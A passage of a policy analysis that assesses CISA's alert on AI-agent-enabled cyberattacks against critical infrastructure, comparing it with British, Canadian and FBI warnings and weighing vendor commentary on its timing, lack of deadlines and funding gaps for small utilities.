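In its early December post on a "major step change" in AI's offensive abilities, the NCSC shifted its focus from the frameworks to the models they use. An ARTEX operator can switch to a better model without changing the framework, so CISA's premise could become outdated even if no one releases a new framework.

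The NCSC has also been blunt about spending, which CISA doesn't discuss. The NCSC's news release *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment in resilience.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued two warnings before CISA's guidance. *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), published on 25 October, covered how agentic AI speeds up attacks. *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), published on 21 November, concentrated on internet-facing systems. Greig reports that Canadian officials had dealt with cases in which attackers took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems. The wording is very similar to that of the figure the FBI took from Microsoft, so the Canadians may be describing the same intrusions rather than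 providing independent support.

Canada's advice also goes furthest beyond improving basic security. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence* tells organisations to assume that AI-driven attacks may get past preventive controls and arrive well before suppliers can publish fixes. Many operators of critical infrastructure will therefore need to be ready to work "in a compromised or disconnected state".

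For the utility, this would mean treating and pumping water for days without the office network, with operators who have practised doing so and supplies that don't have to be ordered online. That takes far more effort than adding a line to a response plan. The FBI's sixth response is similar but doesn't assume that prevention will fail. CISA comes closest when it asks for segmentation and containment, which limit damage after a break-in, but it never asks organisations to plan for operating while an intruder is still present.

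The agencies otherwise agree on most points. All of them say AI agents make attacks faster, and none suggests that buying a new product would solve the problem. Otto reports similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany in the same week. The Swiss had just confirmed their first attacks in which an AI agent helped with the intrusion. The agencies' agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than the same number of separate investigations would be, because they share information and cite one another.

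### Whether the alert came too late

Most of the published reaction comes from people in the security business. Zurier quotes five, and all of them work for companies that sell security products or services:

- Harry Thomas of Frenos, which assesses the security of industrial systems
- John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, which sells penetration tests and monitoring
- Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, which sells segmentation software
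- Roy Katmor of Orchid Security, which sells tools for managing identities
- Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, which sells password and access management

Thomas was glad that CISA had published the alert but said, "I think we're late." CISA published it 17 days after the FBI's Flash on ARTEX and about five weeks after the first Canadian bulletin. At the weekly rates Intezer measured after ARTEX left GitHub, 4,500 to 6,500 new consoles would have appeared in those five weeks, though not all would have belonged to attackers.

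Organisations that followed the Performance Goals already had most of the protections in the December guidance, which suggests that CISA needed little new research to repeat the advice in October. In defence of the wait, CISA could point to this same overlap, to BOD 26-04, which it issued in June, and to its response to incidents throughout the autumn.

It is harder to show that an earlier alert would have prevented much. Otto writes that the warnings came too slowly and cites the agentic activity that the Canadian government discovered, but that case is weak evidence that publishing sooner is enough. Canada's own cyber agency had warned about such attacks five weeks before the government's statement. The intruders may have arrived before that warning, or it may not have led anyone to act in time.

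The alert may have come before the next group of attackers is ready. Ian Gray of Flashpoint, a company that sells threat intelligence, told Otto that criminals on Russian-language forums were still looking for tutors to teach them how to run the frameworks. Gray is watching for pay-per-use services that would run the frameworks for them, similar to the services ransomware gangs offered less skilled criminals. An organisation that fixes its weaknesses this winter would be ready before such services spread.

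### Whether it adds enough

CISA's supporters see the repetition of old advice as a strength. Guccione praised the agency for not presenting AI products as the only answer to AI attacks, and said organisations can't build reliable AI defences on a broken foundation. Agents mostly exploit weaknesses that defenders already know about, so the advice to fix those weaknesses is still right.

Guccione, whose company Keeper sells tools for locking down privileged access, takes the argument too far when he says that organisations can "neutralize" the attackers' advantage in speed and scale by doing so. Good access controls leave the agents with less to find, but don't slow them down. Guccione also credits CISA with the view that "visibility and zero-trust fundamentals win every time". CISA says nothing like that in the alert and doesn't mention zero trust, an approach in which no user or machine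 is trusted by default.

Katmor made a stronger objection, welcoming the advice but saying that "issuing guidance alone won't close the gap". CISA has recommended segmentation in the StopRansomware Guide since 2020, and many networks still lack it. Organisations that have not followed this advice for six years usually know about it but lack staff, money or permission to interrupt a service, and an eleventh document on the subject won't provide these. The new material on containment is more likely to change behaviour, because a small organisation can preapprove an action in one meeting.

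### Deadlines and money

An obvious objection to the alert is that it sets no deadlines, though none of Zurier's five speakers raised it. The only timing CISA gives for the ten measures is "immediately," and nobody can do all ten that quickly. The usual reply is that CISA can only give advice in an alert.

The alert has no compulsory deadlines, but CISA could still have suggested some. The Performance Goals are also voluntary, and they include a drill at least once a year. In the alert, CISA asks for exercises "regularly". It could have proposed that organisations name within a week the people who are allowed to act, and test one containment step within a month. A single time limit for containment would be less helpful, because a chlorine pump needs much more caution than an office laptop.

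Money is the more serious problem for small operators. Thomas, Eichenbaum and Katmor all asked for federal funding for shared monitoring or automation. CISA can't provide it in an alert, because Congress decides how much the government spends. Still, an organisation with four IT staff can't follow the guidance at the pace CISA wants without giving up other work.

Strand defends the alert even though it comes without funding, comparing the government to a weather station that warns people and leaves them to prepare. An official warning can help those who want to prepare. For example, a utility's IT manager who has asked for a new login gateway for years can now show the board that CISA has seen these attacks on critical infrastructure. Board members who still refuse may have to explain that decision after a breach.

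The alert can push a utility to spend more on containment only if the utility has money to reallocate. A rural utility that can't raise its rates gets the same warning and responsibility but still can't afford a new gateway. Where the board does have a choice, the manager will need cost estimates and an order of priority as well as the warning. CISA's older cost and impact ratings are a better starting point for those than anything in the alert.
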